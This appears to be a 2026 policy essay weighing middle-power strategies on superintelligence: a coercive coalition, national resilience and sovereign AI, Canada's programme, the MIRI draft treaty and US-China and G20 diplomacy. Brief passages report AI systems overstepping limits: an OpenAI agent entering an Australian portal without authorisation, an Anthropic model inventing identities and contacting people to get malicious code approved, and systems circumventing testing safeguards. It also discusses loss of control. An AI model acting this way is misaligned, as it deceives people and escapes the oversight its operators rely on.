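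None of this would start until the signatories had at least 20 percent of both the world's GDP and its population. Governments could therefore sign early to show one another that they were willing, without immediately provoking anyone or paying for sanctions too weak to work. The population condition is harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia easily produce a fifth of the world's output but have only about a tenth of its people. India alone could make up the difference. Without it, the coalition would need several countries the size of Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria. Yet India has great-power ambitions and a public that largely trusts the United States on AI.

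A leading power could escape the penalties by joining the verification framework. The researchers hope that membership would become more attractive as the coalition grew, and that rivalry between the leading powers would eventually help the coalition. If China joined, for example, it could add to the pressure on the United States, which would then risk being isolated from most of the world. The first leading power to join would have to stop its own research while its rival continued, so it would need to believe that the coalition could restrain the rival. MIRI argues that a halt can work without every country if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Middle powers do not control all of these. Nvidia, which designs most of the leading chips and is part of the supply chain in Miotti's own account, is American.

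### Whether threats would work

The plan makes sense only if superintelligence is possible and would probably either be disastrous or give its owner overwhelming power. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. Miotti sees no technical way to keep control of such a system. Many AI researchers are less pessimistic, and no experiment can settle the matter in advance. The evidence that AI has military value is stronger. Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, the head of the US National Security Agency, as confirming that Mythos broke into nearly all of the agency's classified systems within hours.

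Being militarily useful is still far from securing permanent dominance. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could easily overcome nuclear deterrence. A country can keep its nuclear command systems off every network, and an attack that missed a few dozen warheads would still invite retaliation. A rival might also stay close behind by copying or stealing the leader's models. But nuclear weapons do not protect anyone from an AI that its own developers cannot control, so this objection does not answer much of the case for a halt.

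Whether the coalition needs penalties also depends on why the leading powers would race. If each would prefer that both stop and races only because it expects the other to, good verification could be enough, and threats might just make both more suspicious. But if one of them wants to win, inspections alone will not persuade it to stop, and the coalition would have to make the penalties outweigh that country's expected gain from winning. The plan includes both inspections and penalties, but its new ideas are mostly about penalties.

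The closest research on such threats concerns the United States and China. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have argued that each country will forcibly stop the other from building superintelligence alone, by cyberattack or even by strikes on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Delaney divides the argument into three claims. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to destroy its position as a great power, a 60 percent chance that China's actions will then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 percent chance that all three claims hold.

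These are one researcher's guesses, and they do not apply directly to middle powers. A coalition would begin with trade measures, which are less likely than an attack to start a war. It would also have much less military power than China to back them up.

Delaney thinks China would probably notice the danger in advance, because its spies are capable and American AI projects are poorly secured. A sudden breakthrough could still surprise it, and it might follow the technical progress closely but misjudge the consequences. A coalition would be in a worse position. Britain, Canada and Australia get much of their intelligence through an arrangement with the United States, which would be unlikely to help them collect evidence against its own companies.

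Even with good intelligence, nobody knows quite where to set the threshold for a penalty. A nuclear strike is a single event, but AI research can speed up gradually, and a government could add computing capacity in steps too small to provoke a response. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, and it is probably more careful as a result. Vague threats work when one government can decide for itself, but the coalition wants dozens of governments to impose a penalty at the same moment. They would have to agree that a country had crossed the threshold, and a vague threshold would give any reluctant member an excuse to wait.

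Escalation is also hard to limit. AI data centres also serve businesses and armed forces, so a country might see a strike on its data centres as the start of a wider war. Delaney notes that no two nuclear-armed rivals have yet fought a major direct war, and fear of starting the first one might deter China from acting at all. He sees some hope in gradual pressure, which would show how serious China was and leave time to negotiate. The coalition's gradually increasing penalties have the same advantages, at least until they reach the use of force.

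The coalition would have to form early. Its designers accept that a government close to superintelligence might tolerate enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory, so even complete economic isolation might not stop it. One of them, answering a critic online, doubted that countries could organise quickly enough to avoid using any of the penalties. If they were late, he hoped that severe economic measures would slow the leading powers' programmes and give middle powers time to prepare military deterrence. The plan could then depend on the threat of war, although its supporters hope to succeed through diplomacy and trade.

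### Leicht's objections and the replies

Anton Leicht, who wants middle powers to focus on their own national strategies, criticizes the plan in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He calls it "admirably honest" about what it would take to change American or Chinese AI development from outside, but thinks this shows how unrealistic the goal is. He argues that countries would have to threaten an old ally's critical digital infrastructure, with no way to back down and great rewards for any member that defected. He thinks it would be impossible to persuade governments with such different politics to agree to this.

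The complaint about stepping back is only partly fair. The state under pressure can end it by joining the coalition, but the members have no equally good way out. A government that had broken off AI trade with the United States could not simply restore it if the sanctions failed, because Washington would have little reason to forgive it quickly.

The researchers have conceded more on defection. Their critic pointed out that the United States could pressure members one at a time, even if they had promised to share the costs. The researchers replied that the first version of their proposal had not dealt with this, and that very heavy penalties for leaving might help. But such penalties would also make governments more reluctant to join, and the remaining members would have to punish a former partner while already sanctioning a great power.

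The same reply put more weight on conviction, arguing that a government that joined for shallow reasons would be easy to buy off. Leaders would be much harder to tempt if they believed that even the best outcome of the race was an all-powerful United States that had, in effect, dissolved their country. MIRI's *The Coalition* supports this with examples of enemies that cooperated against a greater threat. Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan, and the United States and Iran fought on the same side in Iraq against Islamic State. In both cases, though, the enemy was already seizing territory. The threat from superintelligence is still a forecast, and those trying to build it also sell useful products to the countries that would have to stop them.

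Leicht's remaining objection is that the idea causes offence even if nobody adopts it. Americans would see foreigners trying to regulate their economy without the consent of American voters. Governments in middle powers, already short of money and influence, would distrust advisers who asked them to devote both to a global mission. He thinks safety groups have already made treaties harder to get by talking publicly about constraining the United States from abroad. Miotti would dispute that this is a global mission, since no country gains from a technology that could wipe out its people. That is a fair answer for anyone who accepts the danger, but it has not persuaded the British government, which rejects even a pause.

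Leicht thinks countries with strong positions in the chip supply chain could disrupt AI development, but that doing so would be economic suicide. He worries that they might try it in desperation if the next few years go badly enough. A coalition of frightened governments is therefore more plausible than his criticism of the plan might suggest, but he regards it as a danger to avoid.

ControlAI's more recent campaigning relies less on coercing the United States. In his June 2026 article, Miotti asks Washington to ban superintelligence at home and work with other countries on a treaty. Treaty members could respond to anyone outside it with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. He counts more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who have warned of the extinction risk and called for binding limits, up to a ban. Their support for limits does not show that they would agree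 to sanction the United States.

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that bills to ban superintelligence have since appeared in both Britain and the United States. ControlAI describes the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar as the first of its kind in America. If Congress passed it, the coalition would need to do far less to compel a halt, and nobody could fairly accuse its members of bypassing American voters.

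## The case for putting national capacity and resilience first

Leicht's criticism of the coercive coalition is part of a wider argument that middle powers should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI, and should prepare for its arrival instead. He thinks they should do this by defending themselves against misuse, putting AI to good use at home and staying rich enough for others to take them seriously.

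### Why Leicht would stop trying to steer

Leicht thinks foreign rules influence American technology companies most when few politicians are paying attention. He suggests that the EU's privacy law succeeded because technical officials negotiated the details and companies adapted before serious opposition formed. AI has since become a political issue for presidents and voters. Leicht thinks the EU's AI Act is already faltering, and he expects any developer that finds a foreign rule burdensome to ask the US government for help. He doubts that a Democratic administration would welcome European regulation either.

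A failed attempt also uses up AI safety groups' limited staff and money, and loses them the trust of their governments. Leicht complains that many of these groups have hesitated to support new European data centres because the centres might add another competitor to the AI race. A finance minister trying to attract investment would see little value in advice from such groups.

Leicht's positive case begins with misuse. Criminals may see people in rich middle powers as good targets for blackmail, exploitation and terrorism, and governments there have paid less attention to AI, so their defences may be late. If the US government became worried about misuse, it might regulate the models, but Leicht thinks European governments cannot do that and would have to pay for defences instead. He wants them to develop protective technology faster than dangerous capabilities spread, such as software that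 repairs security flaws before attackers find them. Europe and parts of East Asia are already rearming, which gives such projects a budget and a political justification.

The claim that middle powers will be hit first is only a guess, since Americans are at least as rich a target. But the defences would be worth having even if that guess is wrong, and no other country has to agree to them.

Leicht's second concern is economic. Suppose an insurer in Toronto replaces a thousand claims handlers with a model from a company in California. Wages that Canada used to tax become fees paid to that company. The United States can tax the company's profits and share out the proceeds, but Leicht sees little that a middle power could do. Canada had the legal power to tax the revenue of large digital companies, but it lacked the bargaining strength to keep its tax, which it scrapped in June 2025 after President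 Trump broke off trade talks over it.

Forethought gives a reason to be more hopeful. AI creates value only when combined with things like factories, skilled people and customer relationships, most of which are outside the United States. The makers of general-purpose technologies have often kept only a small share of the gains. If several AI companies compete on price, the Toronto insurer may keep most of the savings, and Canada can tax the insurer. The claims handlers would still need the government to pass some of that money on to them.

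Leicht also worries that a country with a temporary lead in AI might attack a rival while the lead lasted, or that a country falling behind might attack before it was too late. He therefore thinks better-prepared middle powers would make the path to superintelligence safer for everyone, even if their governments became less interested in regulating frontier models as a result.

Much of Leicht's practical advice is for the safety movement. He wants funders to support new organisations that work openly for their own country's interests, and training programmes to accept researchers who want to do the same. Existing groups could join them by publicly breaking with their old proposals, though he would leave a few groups to argue for global rules. Those who went into government would help write national strategies that take seriously how far AI might transform the economy. Middle powers could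 regain influence over AI development if they became strong enough to act as a "third center of gravity" alongside the United States and China, but he thinks they can get there only by pursuing their own interests first.

### Three programmes for depending less on others

Sovereign AI is national policy to develop, host or control AI in order to depend less on foreign suppliers. Few of its advocates expect full independence. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (February 2026) treats some dependence as unavoidable and describes four ways to manage it.

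A country can specialise in something that other countries need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC is the largest contract chipmaker. Choosing the next speciality is difficult because no one yet knows what future AI will require. A country must also keep its successful companies. Chatham House regards Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014, for more than $500 million, as a major strategic loss for Britain, and recommends that governments have the power to block such sales.

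A country can also align with one leading power in return for access to its technology. The United Arab Emirates did this from a strong position, using its money and energy to become the first international partner in Stargate, an American data-centre programme. Chatham House advises countries that do this to get the terms in writing, including when the leading power may suspend access, and to keep enough expertise at home to leave the arrangement. The June order against Anthropic showed why such terms matter, but most countries will probably struggle to get them, as the EU did.

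Countries can also share the cost of data centres and research, and bargain with suppliers together, which makes it harder to isolate any one of them. The EU has gone furthest, though its members still rely overwhelmingly on American companies for cloud services and frontier models.

Japan prefers to hedge by combining American chips and cloud services with a domestic telecoms network and Japanese-language models for government. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make hedging easier because a foreign government cannot switch off a copy on a ministry's own servers. But hedging requires skilled staff to make the different systems work together, and it may make the United States, China and Europe suspicious.

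Brookings proposes a joint industrial programme for Europe, Japan and South Korea, which it calls "modular sovereignty". The members would pool whatever needs scale, such as computing, testing and large training runs, while each kept control over how it used the results. They would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and telecoms, where buyers may care more about who controls a system, and under whose law, than about its price. They could not expect to compete with China on price, since 54 percent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went there.

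Governments would create the demand by committing a fixed share of their purchases in these areas for several years and opening their tenders to one another's companies. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, so even a small share would give suppliers contracts they could borrow against. Trade rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, but Brookings proposes that governments make aggressive use of the security exceptions in those rules.

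The obvious weakness is money, because the programme would need several hundred billion dollars and the most likely European and national sources can provide only tens of billions. The programme also needs someone to be responsible for the result. Airbus had a company to build the aircraft and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had a standards association and little capital, and after years of work it had produced no competitor to the American cloud companies.

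Brookings would start with Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and factories. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it will still depend on American export policy. The programme would reduce this dependence only slightly, by stockpiling chips, supporting Asian chipmakers and keeping open-weight models in reserve.

Forethought plans for a more extreme future, in which the United States develops superintelligence and might produce 99 percent of the world's output. In the first stage, allies help the United States compete with China and insist on the same commercial access to frontier models as American firms get, with comparable access for their armed forces. They host data centres for American AI companies and buy shares in those companies in return for guarantees. They also prepare a credible alternative: selling chips and chipmaking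 equipment to China instead. Later, they might demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington broke the deal.

That last demand is at least as threatening as the penalties Leicht objects to in the coercive coalition, although its purpose is to secure access to AI rather than stop it. Brookings advises against any use of supply-chain positions to apply pressure, because it would invite a confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It expects some American retaliation, such as extra licence conditions on advanced chips, even against a friendly programme.

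The two also disagree about dependence on American models. Forethought wants middle powers to use them widely, so that AI companies would lose a lot of business by cutting them off. Brookings worries that once foreign systems are part of factories and infrastructure, replacing them will become too expensive. The June order supports Brookings on this point, because Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep its foreign customers but did not get to decide.

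Forethought's second stage, a superintelligence that refuses to overpower other countries, is a fallback in case middle powers cannot keep up. The United States might accept this limit because it could still become as rich as it liked. But the limit would offer little protection if a later president could have the system retrained or replaced. To make it binding, Americans would have to hand military and political power to AI permanently. Forethought admits that they might find this insane, and that the arrangement would be very hard to verify. Inspectors would have to check how developers had trained the system and also judge whether people or other AI systems could ever overpower it.

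An AI that nobody can overrule is also what people worried about loss of control most want to avoid. The plan's first steps are more sensible. Middle powers would ask to see the specifications of the models the US government uses and argue that military AI should comply with international law.

### What Canada is doing

Canada once planned to regulate AI as a whole. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022, would have imposed duties on "high-impact" systems but left the definition of that term to later regulations. ChatGPT appeared a few months later, and in late 2023 the government tried to extend the bill to general-purpose models. Critics found the bill vague, and it died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Lametti told the Council on Foreign Relations that the bill had been moving towards the European model.

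Carney's AI minister, Evan Solomon, took office promising not to "over-index" on regulation. According to paNOW, he also said that Canada would not govern AI alone if the United States and China had no interest in doing so.

The replacement is AI for All, a strategy the government released in June 2026. *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published by ISED, the federal industry department, promises privacy and online safety laws, a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products and free AI training. The government wants 60 percent of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12 percent. Most of the money is for capacity and adoption. On top of more than C$2 billion already committed to computing, the strategy includes C$700 million to make computing affordable for smaller companies, C$500 million for a fund that can buy stakes in AI companies and C$500 million for regional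 adoption programmes. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gets C$50 million to track risks, do research and evaluate models.

On 29 October, Carney went further and committed up to C$1.6 billion to buy a stake in Cohere, the Toronto AI company. In return, according to the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) in *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, the company must create at least 1,000 technical jobs and spend at least C$1.7 billion on computing in Canada by 2030, keep its headquarters in the country, invest in research partnerships and continue to work with the safety institute. The government will pay in stages and check progress.

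The strategy calls Cohere one of a handful of frontier model companies in the world. Cohere does not yet qualify by the measure Schwab and colleagues use, but the new money is meant to pay for far more advanced models. Canada is therefore attempting what Forethought advises middle powers against. It is also combining several routes, in Chatham House's terms, because it formed a Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany in February to share models, infrastructure and evaluation standards.

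Lametti's explanation is mostly about dependence. He describes AI as an economic priority in a "post-Davos world", and thinks the real digital divide is between the computing power of a few companies and that of every government, including the American one. Solomon makes the same point more bluntly, warning that Canada will have to rent AI from others if it does not build its own (Reynolds, 2026, *Build out artificial intelligence here or ‘rent’ from neighbours, AI minister says*).

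The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Canadian-owned computing is harder for foreigners to restrict, but will be smaller and probably more expensive than what American companies rent out, and will use money that could have gone to adoption. The government cites an estimate that Canadian businesses will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030. The data centres it is negotiating with private partners would supply 0.85 gigawatts by then, about 15 percent of that need. They would also still depend on imported chips.

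That may be enough if the aim is to keep essential services running. Policy Options (2026), a Canadian policy magazine, proposes judging sovereign AI by whether a hospital, tax agency or emergency office could keep working through an export restriction, a cyber incident or a sudden price rise. This tests resilience better than most of the government's targets, which measure jobs, users and economic growth. None of the published conditions on the Cohere investment requires the company to support public services in an emergency. Faster adoption could make Canada less resilient if most of the new users choose American models and have no backup.

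Lametti does not see national capacity as a substitute for diplomacy. In The Canadian Press' *UN ambassador Lametti* (2026), he says that countries do not want to be "technology-takers" and that the UN is the only place where all of them can have a voice. For other purposes he favours smaller groups. He told Global News that Canada has set up several relationships that "work for specific issues", which is how he understands Carney's variable geometry. Critics find this part of the strategy underdeveloped. CIGI's *Canada’s AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy* supports the instinct to cooperate but argues that the government should turn it into shared computing, joint research and common standards, and decide which international forums it intends to lead.

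### Loss of control abroad

The main objection to all these programmes is that a country cannot keep a dangerous AI out by owning its own data centres. If an American company lost control of a system powerful enough to overwhelm the United States, Canada would be no safer for having invested in Cohere. Minor examples of the problem already exist. In September, Carney and the leaders of 19 other countries signed a statement at the UN that warned of AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and getting into real-world systems without permission (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

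Resilience helps against incidents of this size. An AI agent that breaks out of a test gets into a hospital's network through the same kinds of flaws a criminal would use, so repairing them protects against both. Backups and staff who can work without the network are useful whatever caused the failure. But these measures depend on the attacker being limited and on people eventually regaining control, which would not happen in the worst cases.

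Leicht answers that middle powers could not prevent those cases anyway. If they have no influence over American developers, trying to influence those developers is wasted effort, however terrible the danger, and the same effort could reduce harms that governments can do something about. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it depends on middle powers' influence being close to zero. If a coalition had even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe, that chance could be worth more than a better industrial strategy.

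Leicht can also reply that strength at home may bring influence later, but building that strength will take years. The EU's first large AI computing centres will not open until about mid-2028, Noetra plans to have its main robotics model around fiscal year 2030, and Canada's public supercomputer is due by 2031. If companies build uncontrollable systems before then, middle powers will have become strong too late to influence the outcome. The argument for building capacity first is therefore much more convincing if AI progress is slow, although Leicht takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously.

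The choice may also be less stark than Leicht suggests. The safety institute's C$50 million is about 3 percent of what Canada may spend on Cohere, so testing hardly competes with industrial policy for money. His stronger point is that it competes for political goodwill. Carney signed the UN statement on the day Trump told the General Assembly he rejected global control of AI, and five weeks later Nvidia joined Canada in investing in Cohere. Canada does not seem to have had to choose, but one case is weak evidence, particularly as the statement was only a call for countries to explore creating an international institution.

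Solomon's position has shifted. In September he supported international work on safety but suggested that Canada was not leading it. On 3 December he said that a global AI safety board was needed very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). Canada has one of the most ambitious capacity programmes of any middle power, but its AI minister evidently does not think capacity alone will be enough.

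## The case that the United States and China must be included

People who hold the fourth view expect any global AI safety board to achieve little without the United States and China, because companies in those two countries train nearly all frontier models. They trust the leading powers no more than other writers do, and they think mutual distrust is a reason to bind both powers by treaty and send in inspectors.

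### Why one absentee may be enough

If nobody could control superintelligence, a treaty on it could not tolerate a single exception, because one developer outside the treaty could cause the whole disaster. Most treaties can tolerate a few. A fishing quota, for example, still protects most of the fish if nine-tenths of the fleet keeps to it. The MIRI paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes the comparison with nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty still gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built the bomb.

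A treaty without the leading powers would also fail to bind the developers of the most advanced models. If every middle power stopped training models, the most advanced American and Chinese models would probably arrive with little delay. The MIRI researchers estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause that nobody enforced elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years before the next country caught up. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that the two powers have to join first and that other countries have to join before long.

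The leading powers also give each other reasons to hurry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a country that races may lose the race, start a war or lose control of its own AI. War is a risk partly because governments cannot count an enemy's AI capabilities as they can its planes and missiles, so both sides may expect to win. One side may not know that the other has already broken into its systems. Canada or Japan could do little to calm these fears, since Washington and Beijing are afraid of each other. A middle-power coalition that tried to compel a halt would have to slow both at about the same rate, or the one it slowed more would have a new reason to resist.

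Writers disagree about whether China is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to get there first, so they want the United States to improve safety both on its own and with China, and to avoid provoking a race. If they are right, the main obstacle to an agreement is the United States, but American restraint will not be enough if China is already racing.

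The argument is much weaker for smaller dangers. A country can reduce fraud, or keep badly tested software out of its hospitals, whether or not China does the same.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

The MIRI draft would put an Executive Council in charge of the treaty, with the United States and China as its only initial members. The council would set policy, adopt the budget and approve challenge inspections, which let inspectors visit a site that another member suspects. New decisions would need consensus, so either country could block them. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a Director-General appointed for four years. In an emergency, the Director-General could change the limits on training immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

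The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Training runs below 10^22 operations would need no permission. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and the treaty would ban anything larger, with exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The ban would start at a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so nobody could train a comparable model the same way. People could keep using existing models, but developers could use no more than 10^23 operations to train them further.

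Verification would begin with the chips, because they are expensive and specialised, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. Governments would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) into a monitored facility. Inspectors would need continuing physical access at first, because no existing remote checks are reliable enough.

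A hidden cluster of sixteen H100s would be a poor way to break the ban, because it would need about two years at full speed to perform 10^24 operations. But it could perform 10^22 operations in about a week, so someone could easily carry out a run that the treaty required them to report, and inspectors might never find out.

Limits on computing would not last without limits on research. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for five years, developers could match today's models with less than half a percent of the computing, and the monitoring would have to cover ever smaller machines. The draft would therefore restrict research into better training methods and use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. The MIRI researchers think this is practical because only thousands or tens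 of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The research restrictions are still the least convincing part of the plan, because people can work on ideas without a data centre, and the researchers accept that a covert state project might escape detection.

Other countries could join the treaty but would have little formal power. The United States and China would encourage them to join with security, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions. The council could invite selected members to its debates and show them sensitive information, but only council members would have a veto. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written approval for every training run above 10^22 operations in any member country. If Canada joined, either government could therefore refuse to let Cohere train its next large model, however much Canada had invested in the company.

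The arrangement has one attraction for a government that trusts neither power, because American and Chinese inspectors would each have strong reason to catch the other side cheating. It would protect much less against anything the two agreed on, such as raising the limits to suit themselves. The draft allows for adding states with significant power or leverage over AI development to the council. Middle powers would have a better claim to a seat if they had already pooled their testers or supplied something the chip industry needed, so the plan gives them a reason to organise before the great powers are ready.

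Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China regards it as part of its territory and is very unlikely to accept it as an equal party to an agreement. The MIRI researchers suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, in which it considers itself bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admits international inspectors without being a member.

They concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to accept any of this. They also describe a staged version that would start with transparency and confidence-building and move to the full ban later.

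### Waiting for a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, Chatham House, March 2026) argues that the United States sees no reason to limit its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that would expose its developers' confidential training methods and model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Both governments see AI as a contest for strategic advantage. In the paper's view, a disaster might change that, but better summits and clearer principles will not.

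The crisis could be a financial market frozen by AI failures, an autonomous weapon that attacked the wrong target, or a system that people could no longer control. Governments would have less time to argue, and blocking an agreement would become harder to defend. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the nuclear safety rules adopted after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and the Financial Stability Board and stricter bank capital rules that followed the crash of 2007–08. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 led countries to strengthen their cyber authorities. The response to COVID-19 was much less coordinated, so a crisis alone is not enough to make countries cooperate.

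The response to a crisis seems to depend on whether institutions and expertise already exist. At the time of Chernobyl, the International Atomic Energy Agency was almost thirty years old, and within five months governments adopted conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping the victims. But neither those conventions nor the banking rules banned the industry they covered. These precedents make it plausible that an AI crisis would produce incident reporting and safety standards. They offer less support for expecting a ban on superintelligence.

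Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaty texts with agreed red lines in advance, so that diplomats do not have to start from nothing. Governments would also give AI safety institutes formal emergency powers and set the conditions for using them beforehand. They would need the technical means to shut down models, and contacts between experts in rival countries. Middle powers could do much of this without permission from the United States or China.

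The crisis would have to be bad enough to change minds but mild enough to recover from, and nobody can count on that if the danger is loss of control. A crisis could also make the two powers more hostile to each other. If an American model shut down part of the Chinese electricity grid, Beijing might reasonably suspect an attack and would have to decide how to respond before investigators knew the cause. Wilkinson and colleagues want back-channels in place early partly because of the danger of blaming the wrong party.

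### What the two powers have agreed

The events of 2026 were a small test of their argument. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without authorisation in June. In August, it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to get malicious code approved. A researcher then resigned publicly from Anthropic, and several heads of AI companies called for stricter regulation. Trump called the fear of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and Beijing-backed media dismissed the warnings as a ploy to help America, but the two governments had agreed to talk by the end of September.

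The two countries' written commitments are short. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), issued after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. The next exchange was due by November. China's State Council published almost the same two commitments in a separate statement a day later. Neither statement limited what a company could train or release, and the commitments did not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

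The American text calls the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the two countries are negotiating about systems that surpass people. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text kept "AI".

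Xi went further in his spoken remarks than in writing. He told Trump that the two sides could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", and said that the technology must develop under human control. However, *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes the summit as having more pomp than substance, and reports that Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

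The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, made the most specific claim, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

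If Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement goes further than the one in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But other governments cannot hold either country to a promise that only an American official has described. So far the two powers have promised in writing to talk and to keep a communication channel open. Those promises could prevent a misunderstanding in the kind of crisis Chatham House describes, and they give later negotiators a starting point, but they do not yet restrain anyone's AI development.

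### Britain's G20 presidency

Britain wants to turn this opening into a wider agreement. It takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and the United States and China are both members. Burnham, who became prime minister in July, presented Britain in September as an "honest broker", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. The US government may find this easier to believe than the Chinese government does because, according to Stan (2026) in *'Rise to this moment'*, Burnham used his first UN speech to announce an AI defence partnership with the United States.

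The plan became more definite on 30 November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says that Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, based on four principles. People would have to be able to tell when an AI was going wrong and step in, developers would have to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how developers managed those risks. The fourth principle is to keep AI useful to the public and away from people who would misuse it. The announcement doesn't specify whether any part of the compact would be binding.

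Burnham based his warning on a letter from the AI Security Institute. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute thinks AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it remains "highly uncertain". It sees no reliable evidence that current safety methods will be adequate for much stronger systems. Burnham also accepted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before this month's G20 summit in Miami, a step similar to the advance drafting that Wilkinson and colleagues recommended.

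In December, Krasodomski, who also worked on the crisis paper, argued for a G20 deal that includes both the United States and China. Two months earlier, Chatham House had urged Britain to advance cooperation among middle powers. The two recommendations are compatible if middle powers do the technical preparation and then bring it to the larger forum. The case for a G20 deal is harder to reconcile with the claim in March that better-designed summits could not break the deadlock. A year of incidents and a dialogue between Washington and Beijing may have made another attempt seem worthwhile.

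The main obstacle is that the G20 works by consensus. In September a White House official said that the United States would press the other members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). The G20 might still agree to a compact that creates no new body, but someone would have to choose the independent experts and make sure companies let them in. Britain could end up with American support for the principles but no agreed way to apply them.

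Putting the G20 first also lets any large country that delays the compact delay British law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek common safeguards before it introduces its own AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament to do more. A government that believed agreement was urgent could pursue it and domestic legislation at the same time, and a working British law would show other countries what the principles meant in practice.

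### The Mine Ban Treaty

Canada once dealt with the same problem by leaving the consensus forum. By 1996, UN talks on landmines had produced only weak limits. That year the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Norway, Austria, South Africa and several others helped lead the negotiations, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines pushed hard for the ban. In December 1997, 122 states signed. The United States had joined the final negotiations but left when the others refused its requests for exceptions, including one for Korea. China, Russia, India and Pakistan also stayed out of the treaty.

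Some countries that did not join the mine ban treaty changed their behaviour anyway. Legal trade in the mines almost ceased, and China stopped exporting them. The United States hardly used them after 1991, and in 2014 President Obama ruled out their use outside the Korean Peninsula. Trump lifted that restriction in 2020. Biden restored it in 2022, then sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. Russia has laid huge numbers of them in Ukraine since its full-scale invasion. Treaty members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, but have since risen above 6,000 a year.

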